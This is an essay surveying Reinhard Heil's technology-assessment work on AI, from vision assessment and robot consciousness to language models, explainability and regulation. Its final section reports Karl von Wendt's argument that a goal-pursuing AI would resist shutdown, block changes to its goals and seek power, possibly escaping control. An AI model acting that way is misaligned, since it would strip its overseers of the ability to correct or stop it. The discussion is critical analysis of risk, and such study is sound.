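# Reinhard Heil's writing on machine learning, AI and society

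## Reinhard Heil and technology assessment

Reinhard Heil is a philosopher at the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS), part of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) in Germany. He studied philosophy, sociology and literature at the Technical University of Darmstadt and holds an M.A. His entry in the theological library catalogue IxTheo, *Heil, Reinhard*, lists his research fields as contemporary political philosophy, the philosophy of technology, the social relations of science and nanotechnology studies, but does not mention artificial intelligence (AI). He came to AI through an older subject, the hope that technology will one day rebuild or even replace human beings.

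In 2010 Heil co-edited a German collection on human enhancement, the attempt to raise human abilities above their natural level. *Zukünfte menschlicher Natur* ("Futures of human nature"; Heil and Coenen 2013) traces such ideas from the eugenics movement to the present, and he contributed a chapter on early transhumanism to Göcke and Meier-Hamidi's collection *Designobjekt Mensch*. From 2019 on, Heil wrote more about AI. He published an essay on uploaded minds and superhuman machines, *Die Verbesserung des Menschen* (2019), and, with Christian Wadephul and Karsten Wendland, an article on conscious robots, *Robotik und die Zuschreibung von Bewusstsein* (2019). His handbook chapter on machine learning appeared in 2021. He also co-wrote Frey, Dobroc and colleagues' *Vision Assessment* (2022), a book on method with seven authors. His later publications are a working paper on the ethics of language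 models (2023), an interview on uncontrollable AI (2024) that grew out of a research project on that question, and a co-written review of the academic literature on existential risk from AI (2026).

### Technology assessment, ITAS and the Bundestag

Technology assessment (TA) is research that examines the possible consequences of a technology in order to advise parliaments, governments and the public. Someone assessing a new kind of power grid would look at the engineering as well as prices, jobs, laws and the people likely to object. In their chapter of *Vision Assessment*, Philipp Frey and Christoph Schneider write that TA researchers try to help a democracy through technical change by arguing that more of the groups with a stake in a decision should take part in it, and by looking at the quality of the decisions that result.

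The Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB) advises the German parliament and its committees on scientific and technical change. ITAS has run it since 1990, and since 2013 has done so with two outside partners. According to TAB's *Porträt Armin Grunwald*, the philosopher Armin Grunwald took over ITAS in 1999 and TAB in 2002. The field's German journal is TATuP, whose name stands for technology assessment in theory and practice. It published Heil's article with Christopher Coenen and the 2024 interview.

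One example of TAB's work for parliament is a background paper on ChatGPT, *ChatGPT und andere Computermodelle zur Sprachverarbeitung* (Albrecht, 2023). The members of the Bundestag's research committee who are responsible for TA commissioned it, and Albrecht delivered it less than five months after the chatbot's release. Much of the paper explains how ChatGPT works. ChatGPT is a product of machine learning, in which software derives its behaviour from data instead of from rules written by hand. More exactly, it runs on a large language model, a machine-learning system trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce text. The first version had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and was trained on 300 billion fragments of text. The system first worked through the text largely without supervision, and then human feedback tuned it for conversation.

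Albrecht then discusses possible uses in companies, medicine, journalism, courts, public administration and schools, along with the risks of each. He makes few concrete recommendations because the technology was so new, and instead tries to set out questions that parliament could use to keep monitoring it. He is also wary of the excitement, noting that voice assistants such as Alexa had raised similar hopes and disappointed them. He adds that hype can draw attention away from the conditions under which companies develop and use a technology.

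### Vision assessment

ITAS studies excitement of this kind because, for some technologies, there is nothing yet to assess. People credit them with the power to transform society while any application is still far off, or while nobody knows whether one is possible. Nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms, led TA researchers to change their methods. In the introduction to *Vision Assessment*, of which Heil is the first-named author, Frey and colleagues recall that when researchers tried to check the boldest nanotechnology visions against the state of the science, many were too futuristic and too vague to check. The standard example is autonomous microscopic robots that copy themselves.

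Scientists, politicians, companies and journalists nevertheless used those visions to argue about the opportunities and risks of nanotechnology. They could do so because the stories were vague enough for everyone to read their own interests into them. The arguments then influenced funding, investment and public acceptance, whether or not anyone believed literally in the robots. Vision assessment therefore examines the debate about a technology and the consequences of that debate, rather than the possible consequences of the technology itself.

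In practice, a researcher begins with a claim about the future and sets out what it promises, which problem the promise is meant to solve and by when. The researcher then analyses the claim's assumptions about what is known or technically possible and about what is good or desirable. Grunwald made the analysis of both kinds of assumption the core of the approach when he established it at ITAS. Next, the researcher asks who makes the claim, whom it addresses, how much power the speakers have and who is missing from the conversation. Finally, the researcher asks what effects the claim has in the present.

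For this last step, the ITAS group, which has studied visions since 2012, identified four functions of visions in its case studies. People use a vision to connect the present with a future, to communicate despite different interests, to coordinate what they do, and to motivate or press others into acting. In field experiments with smart grids (electricity networks that use data to match supply and demand), participants had very different skills and little in common except the vision. Their experimental cooperation, which nobody could have planned in advance, depended on this shared point of reference. In FabLabs, which are open workshops with computer-controlled tools, the motivating effect was the most noticeable.

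A practical guide by Schneider et al. (2023) turns all this into lists of questions for other researchers. It distinguishes analysing a vision, evaluating it and designing a better one. According to the guide, researchers must analyse a vision before evaluating it, and should do both before intervening.

One example is Sophia, a talking robot with a human face. Heil, Wadephul and Wendland report that its maker, Hanson Robotics of Hong Kong, sends it around the world as a demonstration of things to come.

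- **The claim.** Robots are on the way to becoming conscious counterparts of human beings.
- **The assumptions.** A human appearance and fluent answers are signs of an inner life, and the answers are the machine's own. AI researchers suspect that people have scripted some of them.
- **The speakers.** A manufacturer with something to sell, marketing and media people, influential laypeople, and some scientists who flirt with the idea.
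- **The effects.** Saudi Arabia gave the robot citizenship in 2017. Critics in the Arab world asked why a machine should have more rights than migrant workers, or than men born in the country to foreign fathers. In 2018 Chancellor Angela Merkel chatted with it on a conference stage about football.

None of these effects required Sophia to be conscious, and an engineer's report on its software would have missed all of them.

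The ITAS texts differ somewhat on how far a vision assessor may ignore whether a vision is true. Alexandra Hausstein writes in her chapter of the 2022 book that vision assessment does not ask whether a vision is feasible or desirable. The introduction is more cautious and describes a realistic evaluation of the promises as indispensable, though it does not explain their influence. Schneider's guide lists plausibility among its criteria for evaluation, along with sustainability, democracy, plurality and a connection to the present. The more cautious position is better, because a warning about a technology may serve the interests of those who issue it and still be correct. A member of parliament who has to decide whether to prepare for the danger needs to know both whose interests the warning serves and whether it is correct.

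Neutrality is another problem. Frey and colleagues state openly that anyone who analyses visions also helps to shape them, and that vision assessment is always social criticism and intervention as well. They also take sides, because they want to make debates about the future more democratic. Scientific experts, business associations and consultancies have far better means of spreading their visions than citizens' groups do, so these debates tend to reproduce existing power. One can reply that a parliament hires advisers to inform it, not to intervene. Frey and colleagues answer that researchers who join a debate by studying it cannot avoid influencing it, and so must reflect on their role. That is a fair answer, but it leaves the reader to judge in each case how much of an assessment is analysis and how much is advocacy.

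### From transhumanism to conscious machines

Heil was interested in visions before the ITAS method took its present form. His 2013 article with Coenen is a history of what people have expected human nature to become. Heil and Coenen distinguish two traditions that are easily confused. Eugenicists feared that the population was degenerating and wanted to bring people closer to a genetic optimum by controlling who had children. The other tradition, which they call technofuturism, aimed to go beyond the natural limits that eugenicists accepted. The traveller and writer Winwood Reade predicted in 1872 that science would transform the human body and that humanity would go on to conquer space. In 1929 the physicist John Desmond Bernal supplied technical details. After up to 120 years of dancing, poetry and sex, a person would continue as a brain in a cylinder with artificial limbs and senses.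 The brains would later link up into compound minds, and machine parts would gradually replace the remaining biological ones.

Transhumanism, the present-day movement for overcoming human limits through technology, continues this line almost unbroken, though its supporters reject the coercive side of eugenics. Heil and Coenen are careful about the word "predecessor" because the earlier writers worked under different conditions, but they consider the continuity real. They are more critical of the academic ethics of their own time, much of which, in their view, speculated about remote possibilities, ignored the historical research and overlooked that the dispute over enhancement was partly about capitalism and the pressure to perform. They therefore wanted vision assessment for the subject. They also find it ironic that TA researchers who examine technological utopias are studying some of their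 own intellectual ancestors, since Bernal, H. G. Wells and other visionaries of the early twentieth century helped to found forecasting, modern research policy and the study of science.

The 2019 essay covers some of the same topics and adds AI. Heil first responds to defenders of enhancement, who often argue that people have always used tools to change themselves and their surroundings, so implants or gene editing merely continue the history of culture. He accepts the premise but denies that much follows from it. If using technology is human nature, then human nature cannot be an objection to new interventions, but this does not settle whether a particular intervention is ethically acceptable.

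He then turns to "postbiology", which has two meanings in the essay. One is the transfer of human consciousness to a computer, which presupposes that consciousness consists entirely of information and is located in the brain. The other is that humanity hands evolution over to its machines. Here Heil discusses the mathematician Irving John Good, who expected an "ultraintelligent" machine before the end of the twentieth century and thought it would be humanity's last invention. He also discusses Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, who wrote about a "singularity", a point after which machines improve themselves so fast that nobody can predict what follows. People now more often use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks, although its definition is disputed.

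In 2019, Heil dismissed the question of whether AI systems might take over the world as conscious beings, or supersede humanity, as academic "in the rather bad sense". He argued that it obscured the problems of existing weak AI, which could already learn in a broad sense. He thought debate about consequences should keep to techniques with some likelihood of being realised, and should not lose sight of the challenges that established techniques already pose.

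This is a sensible rule for allocating limited attention, but it depends on an estimate of likelihood, and the essay gives no way to make one for AI. The wording is also a problem because it ties the takeover to consciousness. The danger Good had in mind, which Heil reports a page earlier, is a machine its makers cannot control, and such a machine would not have to be conscious. Heil later returned to the question in a research project on uncontrollable AI.

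Heil's article with Wadephul and Wendland came out of a federally funded project on suspected consciousness in AI. They argue that, on present knowledge, people who call robots conscious are ascribing to them a property they do not have. This is easy because the word is vague. They list six things it can mean: being awake, attending to something, being in a conscious state, feeling, acting on purpose, and being aware of one's own thoughts and sensations. Engineers can imitate the first five, they say, and then speak of consciousness without worrying about how an imitation differs from an experience. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and avoids the furniture already has some of what certain developers call consciousness, but the public usually uses the word in the sixth sense.

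The article also borrows an argument from the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker. They hold that scientists who say the brain thinks or perceives mistake a part for the whole, since it is the living being that thinks and perceives. On this view, human consciousness requires a brain, but that does not make the brain its seat. This would undercut the hope in robotics of finding the brain processes responsible for consciousness and rebuilding them in hardware.

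Sophia's publicity fits the attribution thesis well. The thesis is weaker as a general claim about machines, because Heil and colleagues also write that whether machines can be conscious depends on which concept of consciousness one adopts. Someone who defines consciousness by function could accept the history of marketing and naive projection and still think a conscious machine is possible. The article does establish the more modest but useful point that a machine's success in convincing an audience is poor evidence of an inner life.

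### The project on trust

From 2020 to 2025 Heil led the ITAS project *Social trust in learning systems*. According to the project description, researchers at the institute were working separately on self-driving cars, the automation of work, attacks that deceive AI systems and methods for explaining these systems' results. The first phase, up to 2022, was meant to develop a common perspective, with trust as the main theme.

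The second phase had three topics: trust in the institutions that regulate AI, the role of trust in dealing with false information, and trust where AI automates work, transport or energy supply. The project treated trust in AI as socio-technical, meaning that it depends on people, institutions and political conflicts as well as on the software. If this view is right, making a system more accurate or explaining it better will not be enough to win trust, since people also ask who operates it and who would step in if it failed. ITAS thought that the European Union's attempts to regulate AI, in particular, still lacked sharp concepts and empirical knowledge. The team included Jascha Bareis, Jutta Jahnel, Torsten Fleischer and Linda Nierling, and many of the project's publications are by Heil's colleagues, especially Bareis.

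## Machine learning and language models

Heil contributed a chapter on AI, *Künstliche Intelligenz/Maschinelles Lernen* (2021), to a German handbook on the ethics of technology. He begins the abstract by saying that anyone who wants to show the ethical challenges of AI must first explain some technical matters and clear away some of the mystification. He adds that the often-described "power of algorithms" rests on several developments that converged. If so, an ethicist who studies only the algorithm will miss much of what gives it influence.

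In April 2023, Heil spoke at a special online meeting about ChatGPT in teaching, held by a higher-education network in Baden-Württemberg. In the published talk, *Einige ethische Implikationen großer Sprachmodelle* (2023), he again explains the models first and then discusses their consequences, using ChatGPT to represent all chatbots of its kind.

### Language models and knowledge

Heil points out that ChatGPT runs on a large language model, not a "large knowledge model". In training, the model captures statistical relations between tokens (words and parts of words), and it produces new text from these patterns. Heil rejects the idea that the program contains Wikipedia and masses of books and looks up its answers there. Laypeople could get that impression because people often said in 2023 that ChatGPT had the knowledge of 2021. Heil therefore judges the output mainly by whether the language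 is correct. If ChatGPT cannot calculate, or produces the claim that the moon is inhabited, he does not see this as a defect in the model. He attributes the problem to users' wrong expectations, which the manufacturers had encouraged.

This usefully corrects the picture of a talking encyclopedia, but the contrast is too sharp. A model that reliably completes "The capital of France is" must have something in its parameters that functions as the fact, even if it stores no sentence about Paris. Heil's later work with his ITAS colleague Wolfgang Eppler more or less concedes this. In *Generative KI für TA*, Eppler and Heil (2025) describe a tension between what a user types and the content a model has learned, and they say that nobody can predict which will prevail when the two conflict. That conflict could not arise if the model had learned only grammar. Heil's point about reliability is sounder,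 since the same process produces true and false sentences with equal fluency.

The remark about calculation is now outdated. In February 2025, *Generative AI in Policy-Oriented Technology Assessment*, by Jahnel, Nentwich and colleagues, cited Heil's talk for the statement that language models do not generate knowledge, and added that nobody should expect them to solve logical problems. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. About 45% of them came with proof code that a computer can check, the Xena Project reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). The model's results include new mathematical knowledge, whatever one calls the process that produced them.

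Heil was more successful in describing what language models are good for. He thought the debate neglected their real strength as interfaces between people, between people and machines, and between machines. He expected them to become universal interfaces, probably soon. His example was the link between ChatGPT and Wolfram Alpha, a program that calculates. ChatGPT translates a question from everyday language into Wolfram's formal language, Wolfram Alpha works out the result, and ChatGPT turns it back into sentences. Heil said that people here are correctly using the language model as a language model, although the translation can still go wrong.

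Two years later ITAS and its Austrian counterpart, the Institute of Technology Assessment in Vienna, briefed the Austrian parliament on AI agents, which use other software as tools and pursue goals without close human supervision. The briefing (ÖAW-ITA 2025) describes this as a move from talking to doing. Heil had anticipated the connection to other software. But an agent that plans and books a holiday does more than serve as an interface, and the briefing raises questions that follow from this, such as who is liable for a wrong booking.

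### Errors and responsibility

The first harm Heil discusses is a case the *Washington Post* reported in April 2023. ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment scandal, named a real law professor as the accused and cited a *Post* article that did not exist. Heil attributes such harm to people giving a language model the authority of a knowledge system. He writes that ChatGPT always produces fiction, which agrees with reality to varying degrees. Search engines also spread false information, but they did not create it or present it with the credibility of a finished text.

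Heil concludes that users must check every output for correctness, or at least for plausibility. He thinks software can do only part of this, because a complete automatic check would require an AI with comprehensive knowledge. He also thinks a person must already know the answer to check it, and he calls this a vicious circle. The problem is less serious than he suggests, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. A reader who has never heard of the law professor can look for the cited article and find that it is missing, and a programmer can run a piece of code. Heil's worry applies best to claims without a source or a test, such as a summary of a long document that the reader has no time to read.

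Heil puts the main responsibility on the providers, who he thinks did not adequately explain the limits of their products. He compares them to Tesla, which calls its driver assistance "Autopilot". OpenAI did display a notice that ChatGPT might produce inaccurate information about people, places or facts, and that it was a free research preview, but Heil thinks this notice mostly protects the company. Software firms have long released unfinished products and improved them while customers use them. He finds this especially worrying here because it shifts responsibility onto users. He also notes that competition was pushing the large companies to release new applications with hardly any ethical scruples.

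A student who reads a plain warning and still hands in an essay with false references can be held responsible for the result. That argument does not extend to the law professor, who had not asked ChatGPT anything and had agreed to no warning. Heil does not draw this distinction between users and third parties, although his own example calls for it and it supports his view that a disclaimer is not enough.

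Heil then argues that if people increasingly reach information through chatbots, the companies behind them become gatekeepers, as search engines and recommendation systems already are. Besides its language model, ChatGPT includes modules that check which questions and answers are permissible. Heil considers such filtering right and important for upholding ethical standards, but objects that companies often do it opaquely and without enough democratic control. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published long documents on how they want their models to behave. The companies still write the rules, but publishing them makes them easier to criticise.

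### Work, education and academic writing

Heil expected the interface function to affect occupations that pass on fairly limited information or produce standard texts. He names law, advice in banks and insurance companies, help desks, travel agencies and much office work. According to Heil, about 40 percent of all employees write short to medium-length texts as part of their job. He thought that work might shift from writing texts to checking them, which he saw as carrying a risk already known from research on automation. The better a system works, the less people monitor it and the more easily they overlook its remaining mistakes.

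Heil's recommendation to check every output will help less each year if people check less as the systems improve. Organisations would then have to build the checks into the work, for instance by reviewing fixed samples or assigning a second reader. In a May briefing written with ITAS, ÖAW-ITA (2026) described AI's effects on jobs and productivity as still unclear and pointed to the methodological limits of labour-market studies.

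In education, Heil's main concern is fairness. Chatbots might help disadvantaged people by translating texts into simple language, letting them operate software in ordinary words and supporting them as they learn. They might also widen the gap, because privileged pupils often already know more and so get more from new media. He recommends equal access and training for everyone who is to use ChatGPT for learning. He supports this with the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft, which classed AI in education as high-risk. The final law is narrower than his summary, since its high-risk list covers uses such as admissions, grading and exam monitoring, but not a chatbot that a pupil uses to revise. The case for equal access therefore rests more on his argument about fairness than on the law.

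Heil gives academic English as a clearer example of a benefit. Most people speak English as an additional language or not at all, and researchers who write in it as an additional language need more time and may fail to present their results well. Springer Nature charged between 400 and 700 dollars to check a 6,000-word article, so researchers who could afford it were able to buy better English. Heil asks why style should matter if academic publishing exists to pass on knowledge. He treats ChatGPT as another tool in line with spellcheckers, search engines and translation programs. He says it is a different question whether pupils and students need to write for themselves in order to learn, and compares it to the use of calculators in mathematics lessons.

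Christoph Richter and Heidrun Allert would object to Heil's comparison. In *Generative Sprachmodelle als Herausforderung für erziehungswissenschaftliche Vorstellungen von Lernen und Sozialisation?*, they argue that educationists who treat language models as tools overlook how the models reshape people's means of experiencing things and expressing themselves. Unlike a spellchecker, a chatbot can supply both the sentence and the thought in it. Heil's comparison still holds for a researcher who has finished the thinking and needs help with English, but it is much weaker for a first-year student who does not yet know what to say.

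Heil ends the talk by arguing that critics of ChatGPT were blaming it for problems it exposed in the universities themselves. Literature search engines probably helped increase the number of unread sources an article cites from one to three or four, but they did not create the problem. ChatGPT lets paper mills, which sell fake research articles, produce more of them, but people buy these articles because careers depend on publications. Heil writes that technology is hardly ever the only cause of a social problem or its only cure, and that while it may need regulation, nobody should overlook the underlying problem.

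The incentive to fake articles is older than the software, but before 2023 each fake took some work, which limited how many there were. A tool that removes this limit makes the problem worse even if the incentive stays the same. Journals may be able to act against the tool's misuse long before anyone reforms academic careers.

### Regulating text generators

Heil wrote the chapter *KI-Textgeneratoren als soziotechnisches Phänomen* (2024) with its first author, Jutta Jahnel, a member of his project on trust. The chapter treats responsibility more systematically. It defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and sorts the risks by who suffers them. Individuals may lose their privacy, face discrimination or receive dangerous advice, as in a test of an early language model for health counselling. Companies may lose trade secrets that employees type into a chat, or fall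 for convincing fraudulent emails. The societal risks it discusses are disinformation, more uniform opinions and languages, electricity consumption and the dominance of the few companies that can pay for the computing power.

They then divide responsibility among developers, companies that use the models in their products, and users. Developers are responsible for the training and the choice of data. When another company builds the model into a product such as a search engine, that company should be responsible for the output, because it better understands how the model is used and the dangers of that use. Users can cause widespread damage by sharing generated texts on social media.

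The company that best knows how the model is used may know very little about the model itself, which it rents and cannot retrain. If it is to carry the responsibility, it needs information from the developer. The European Parliament's June 2023 draft of the AI Act, on which Jahnel and Heil rely, tried to address this with rules for cooperation along the chain. It also set minimum standards for developers of foundation models, the large models on which others build applications.

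Jahnel and Heil consider protection weakest at the level of society. Laws on data protection, copyright and discrimination mainly help individuals and organisations, while measures against generated misinformation were mostly voluntary. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to act on unlawful content once they know about it, but it covers the distribution of texts, not their production. (Jahnel and Heil incorrectly write that the act covers only very large platforms. Its notice procedure applies to hosting services of every size, and only the additional duties on systemic risks are limited to the largest.) They cite a proposal to extend the notice procedure to language models, so that users could flag problematic answers to the developer.

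This would give developers useful information, but the analogy has limits. A platform can delete a post, but a chatbot generates a new text for each request, so its developer must instead change the model or add a filter, which may also affect harmless answers. Also, if a chatbot slanders someone in another person's private chat, the victim may never find out.

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, uses the term "general-purpose AI models" where the draft had "foundation models". Since August 2025 it has required developers of new models to document them, and developers of the most capable ones to assess and reduce systemic risks. These rules partly close the gap the chapter describes, though only for a small number of models.

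### What explanation methods can answer

Explainable AI is the field that develops algorithms to explain AI models, and regulators and researchers often hope that these explanations will make AI trustworthy. Heil co-wrote a critique of the field's promises with Moritz Renftle, who drafted the text, Holger Trittenbach and Michael Poznic. A first version, *Explaining Any ML Model?*, appeared in 2022, five months before ChatGPT. The final article, *What do algorithms explain?* (Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues, 2024), disputes the common reasoning that a model lacks "explainability", an algorithm supplies it, and trust follows. It argues that an explanation may fail to convince anyone, and that people can come to trust a system without one, because of its past performance or the reputation of those who recommend it.

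To find out what the algorithms achieve, they imagine Alice, a curious user whose spam filter has just marked an email as spam, and seven questions she might reasonably ask. The filter is a machine-learning model, a mathematical function that classifies each email as "spam" or "no spam".

| Alice's question | What Renftle and colleagues conclude |
|---|---|
| Why does the filter classify this email as spam? | The answer requires knowing how people created the model, which the algorithms leave out. |
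| How does the filter distinguish spam from no spam? | The algorithms address this question. |
| What distinguishes spam from no spam in the training data? | The algorithms help at most as a side effect. |
| How does the filter work? | This again requires knowing how people created the model. |
| Does it work like Alice's old filter? | For complex models the answer is trivial: hardly ever. |
| Why does it disagree with Alice? | Also trivial, since a complex model will differ from a person. |
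| What distinguishes spam from normal email in general? | This concerns the world, not the model. |

The remaining general question is how to represent a machine-learning model as a simple function of attributes that people understand. This involves two tasks. The first is approximation, which means training a simpler model to imitate the outputs of the complex one. A simpler imitation is usually less faithful, so a user has to choose between an explanation that is easy to follow and one that is accurate. The second is translation, which is needed because a filter may rely on a number that means nothing to Alice. If the number is 1 whenever an email contains the word "money", translation is trivial. If it merely correlates with that word, someone has to discover the correlation, and if it corresponds to no human concept, nobody can translate it.

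Renftle and colleagues may be wrong to eliminate the first question. When Alice asks why an email landed in the spam folder, she probably wants to hear that it would have passed without the word "money", not how engineers chose the training data. Renftle and colleagues mention this kind of answer, a counterfactual explanation, when they discuss the ambiguity of her question. They can still count it as a local approximation of the model, so their account of the two tasks holds. But their conclusion that the algorithms answer only one of the seven questions depends on an unusually demanding reading of "why".

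In *Put it to the Test*, Florian Boge and Axel Mosig (2025) offer another defence of the methods, arguing that the outputs can be valuable when scientists embed them suitably in their research. An experiment can then test what an algorithm has suggested, but this does not help Alice much because she has no laboratory.

Translation was still the harder problem for language models in late 2026, despite some progress. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had been difficult to achieve, but that turning its internal activity into text was proving tractable. Anthropic was already using such tools for monitoring, but did not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. This assessment is close to the modest expectations Renftle and colleagues recommended.

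### Assessors as users

Technology assessors also write reports, search the literature and evaluate interviews, so they have to decide whether to use the systems they study. Eppler and Heil write that advice to politicians requires comprehensible, traceable and non-discriminatory results, with open sources and data. They then list seven structural reasons why language models can't reliably meet these requirements.

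Some of the causes lie in training. The data come largely from the internet, contain gaps that users cannot see, and are too extensive for anyone to check. Developers later correct the models with selected examples, but this can overwrite what a model learned earlier. Models also pick up features that people would ignore, such as a watermark on a picture, so they make mistakes that people do not expect.

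Another cause is delay. A social change happens before anyone describes it. People then write about it, a company finalises the training data, and later it releases the model. This is a serious limitation for an assessor looking for new developments. In the slides for their talk of the same name, Eppler and Heil say that AI can recognise only trends that others have already described. Web search shortens the delay because a chatbot can now find yesterday's article, but it does not help with changes nobody has written about.

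The most philosophical of the causes draws on Jürgen Habermas and Robert Brandom. On their account, people who dispute what is true take up each other's perspectives, give reasons and accept responsibility for what they say. A language model does not make such commitments. A reader can assess a mathematical proof regardless of where it came from, but a parliament seeking political advice needs both a good argument and someone who will defend the judgement in committee and answer for it later.

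Reasoning is the weakest item on the list. Eppler and Heil wrote that generative AI still did rather badly at reliable inference. They traced its lack of common sense partly to the lack of a physical model of the world and of bodily experience. They explained failures on an altered river-crossing puzzle differently, saying that the training data had probably included similar puzzles and that the model wrongly applied their structure to the new one. Systems without bodies produced the mathematics of 2026, which included results that nobody had proved before, so neither cause has prevented formal reasoning, though both may still affect common sense. This also weakens the paper's general claim that structural risks persist while the technology develops. Each of the seven items needs to be tested separately, since a failure in 2025 does not show which ones will last.

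Their practical advice concerns horizon scanning, the systematic search for emerging topics that TAB carries out for the Bundestag. Assessors may use AI to search for sources, group information, suggest ideas, correct and translate texts or prepare slides. They must check that a literature review is complete and that its sources exist, and they should use AI only where they can check its work. The slides add that scenarios may stimulate one's own creativity, and that AI cannot take over the commissioning of expert reports.

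Jahnel and colleagues, who include members of TAB, give a reason for being somewhat bolder. Parliamentary advice has to be timely as well as credible, and they count efficiency among its quality criteria. If an office checks everything twice, its report may be sound but arrive after the vote. Eppler and Heil are sceptical of this pressure. They think academics suffer from a fear of missing out, and they deny that more information is always better. They regard close reading, summarising and writing as part of understanding, which they say machines will never be able to do for people. This view of writing is stricter than the one in Heil's 2023 talk, where he left open how much writing contributes to learning. The stricter view gives assessors a reason to write some summaries themselves, even when a machine could produce accurate ones in seconds.

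## The interview and research project on uncontrollable AI

In March 2024 TATuP published *Künstliche Intelligenz außer Kontrolle?* ("Artificial intelligence out of control?"), a four-page interview in which Heil and Karl von Wendt discuss whether AI could escape human control and threaten humanity's existence. Von Wendt took a doctorate on AI in 1988, founded several start-ups and writes novels under the name Karl Olsberg. When Heil introduces him as a science-fiction writer and an activist, von Wendt replaces "activist" with *Aufklärer*, someone who informs the public. Von Wendt makes the argument in the interview, while Heil asks the questions and gives his own views only in a few remarks.

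### Von Wendt's argument

Von Wendt calls an AI uncontrollable if it can make decisions automatically and can counteract or evade every measure people take to correct or stop them. Such an AI might be more intelligent than people, or it might have spread through technical infrastructure like a virus, so that nobody can remove it. It doesn't need to be conscious. *Uncontrollable AI as an existential risk*, von Wendt's English post on the same subject, requires only "strategic awareness", meaning the system recognises itself as part of its own plan. This avoids the weakness of Heil's 2019 essay, which tied an AI takeover to conscious machines.

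Von Wendt starts from the difficulty of specifying a goal. He argues from economic and decision theory, not from the current state of the technology, and compares an AI to a contractor building a house. The client may not say exactly what he wants, and the contractor may want to do as little as possible for the money. The client also cannot easily check the work, since some defects appear only years later. Von Wendt thinks all three problems are worse with AI, because people understand it less well than they understand each other and cannot take it to court.

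He then argues that any goal leads to further ones. He considers a conflict of interest with people almost inevitable once an AI pursues a goal and can plan with a complex model of the world that includes itself. The AI cannot reach its goal if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to stop people from changing the goal. More power and influence would also help it. These are instrumental goals, which help with almost any other goal, and they conflict with people's wish to correct the AI or turn it off.

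Von Wendt expects the outcome to be bad for people, and often fatal. He cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns that an AI may set any variable its designers forgot to an extreme value. For example, more computing power helps with almost any goal, so an AI might build huge server farms all over the world and heat the climate. Its designers could rule out that outcome, but they may not know every variable that matters, just as nobody knew when industrialisation began that carbon dioxide mattered.

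He concludes that companies should invest in specialised systems and stop developing general AI, at least until people understand it and know how to control it. His favourite example of a specialised system is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He says it will never develop instrumental goals. He also wants more research into the conditions that make an AI uncontrollable, so that people can draw clearer red lines. In 2024 he feared that the critical phase could begin before the end of the decade.

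The comparison with house-building supports the claim about goals but weakens the claim about the outcome. Building contracts are always incomplete, yet most houses are habitable because builders already know what a house is for. Von Wendt's argument requires an AI that lacks this background understanding, or has it and does not act on it. His proposed moratorium would also be hard to maintain because, as he grants, general systems are practical and economically attractive.

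### What Heil says himself

Von Wendt says that Germany still hardly takes the risks of AI seriously. Heil objects that TA researchers, the German Ethics Council and non-governmental organisations have studied them intensively, but he agrees that the risks of uncontrollable AI get less attention. He then lists three positions without adopting any. Elon Musk speaks of an existential threat, the AI researcher Yann LeCun sees mostly wild speculation based on doubtful studies, and the columnist Sascha Lobo warns that AI companies benefit when people worry about future risks instead of present ones.

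In his next question, Heil calls loss of control a possibility that is still very speculative. This is his clearest statement on the substance, and it describes the state of knowledge in early 2024 rather than predicting that nothing will happen. Heil also says that TA avoids concrete statements about the more distant future, but he asks von Wendt for a time horizon anyway. When von Wendt remarks that blind greed has often defeated reason, Heil agrees completely and adds that greed eating brains is probably the only real anthropological constant. This is a comment on people and doesn't show what he expects of AI.

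Heil's other contributions are mostly questions. He asks whether the state of AI justifies thought experiments such as Nick Bostrom's, in which an AI told to make paperclips escapes control. He recalls that the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called in 2023 for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful systems, and asks whether the duties in the EU's AI Act are enough to prevent a loss of control. An interviewer has to raise objections and worries he may not share, so these questions don't show what Heil believes.

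Heil's best question is whether specialised systems like those that already exist could also cause a loss of control. He suggests that the term "general AI" may be misleading here. Von Wendt agrees that human abilities are a poor measure, since an AI that cannot fry an egg might still plan and manipulate people extremely well. Von Wendt also mentions a military system that gets out of control and starts a world war. Such a system could be quite narrow, which is hard to reconcile with his advice to develop specialised AI as the safe alternative.

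Von Wendt was sceptical about the AI Act because nobody understood why systems like GPT-4 make the decisions they do. The EU's Code of Practice has since specified four systemic risks that developers of general-purpose AI must assess, including loss of control, as Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. Developers still need reliable ways to assess these risks.

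### The research project

In 2024 and 2025 Heil led an ITAS project on the same subject, funded by the Federal Ministry of Education and Research. According to ITAS's *Uncontrollable artificial intelligence*, Jutta Jahnel coordinated it, and Clemens Ackerl and Jascha Bareis were the other members. The team planned to evaluate the arguments and study the narratives and visions behind them. Von Wendt had asked for a public debate about arguments instead of motives, but vision assessment also considers the people making the arguments.

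A parallel project at ITAS dealt with systemic risks, such as failures that spread when many AI systems interact. Its call for expert advice, *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, gives blackouts in the energy industry as a possible example. Team members Orwat, Staab and Gazos take up a worry similar to Lobo's in a 2026 conference abstract, *Does the focus on the existential risks of AI detract from attention*. They ask whether the focus on existential risks leaves systemic risks with too little attention, and suggest that work on systemic risks could help connect the two fields.

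Heil's team planned a literature study, a Delphi survey and interviews. In a Delphi survey, researchers question the same experts several times and show them the group's earlier answers. The interviews were meant to test the results and relate them to Germany. The literature study led to *AI Going Rogue?* (2025), the preprint of the 2026 review. As of July 2026, ITAS's list of project publications contained no Delphi results, and none seem to have appeared elsewhere.

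In another Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel 2026), 272 international experts judged each of 24 AI risks more than 5 percent likely to cause catastrophic outcomes. Such estimates record expert opinion but do not show what would have to happen for a catastrophe to occur.

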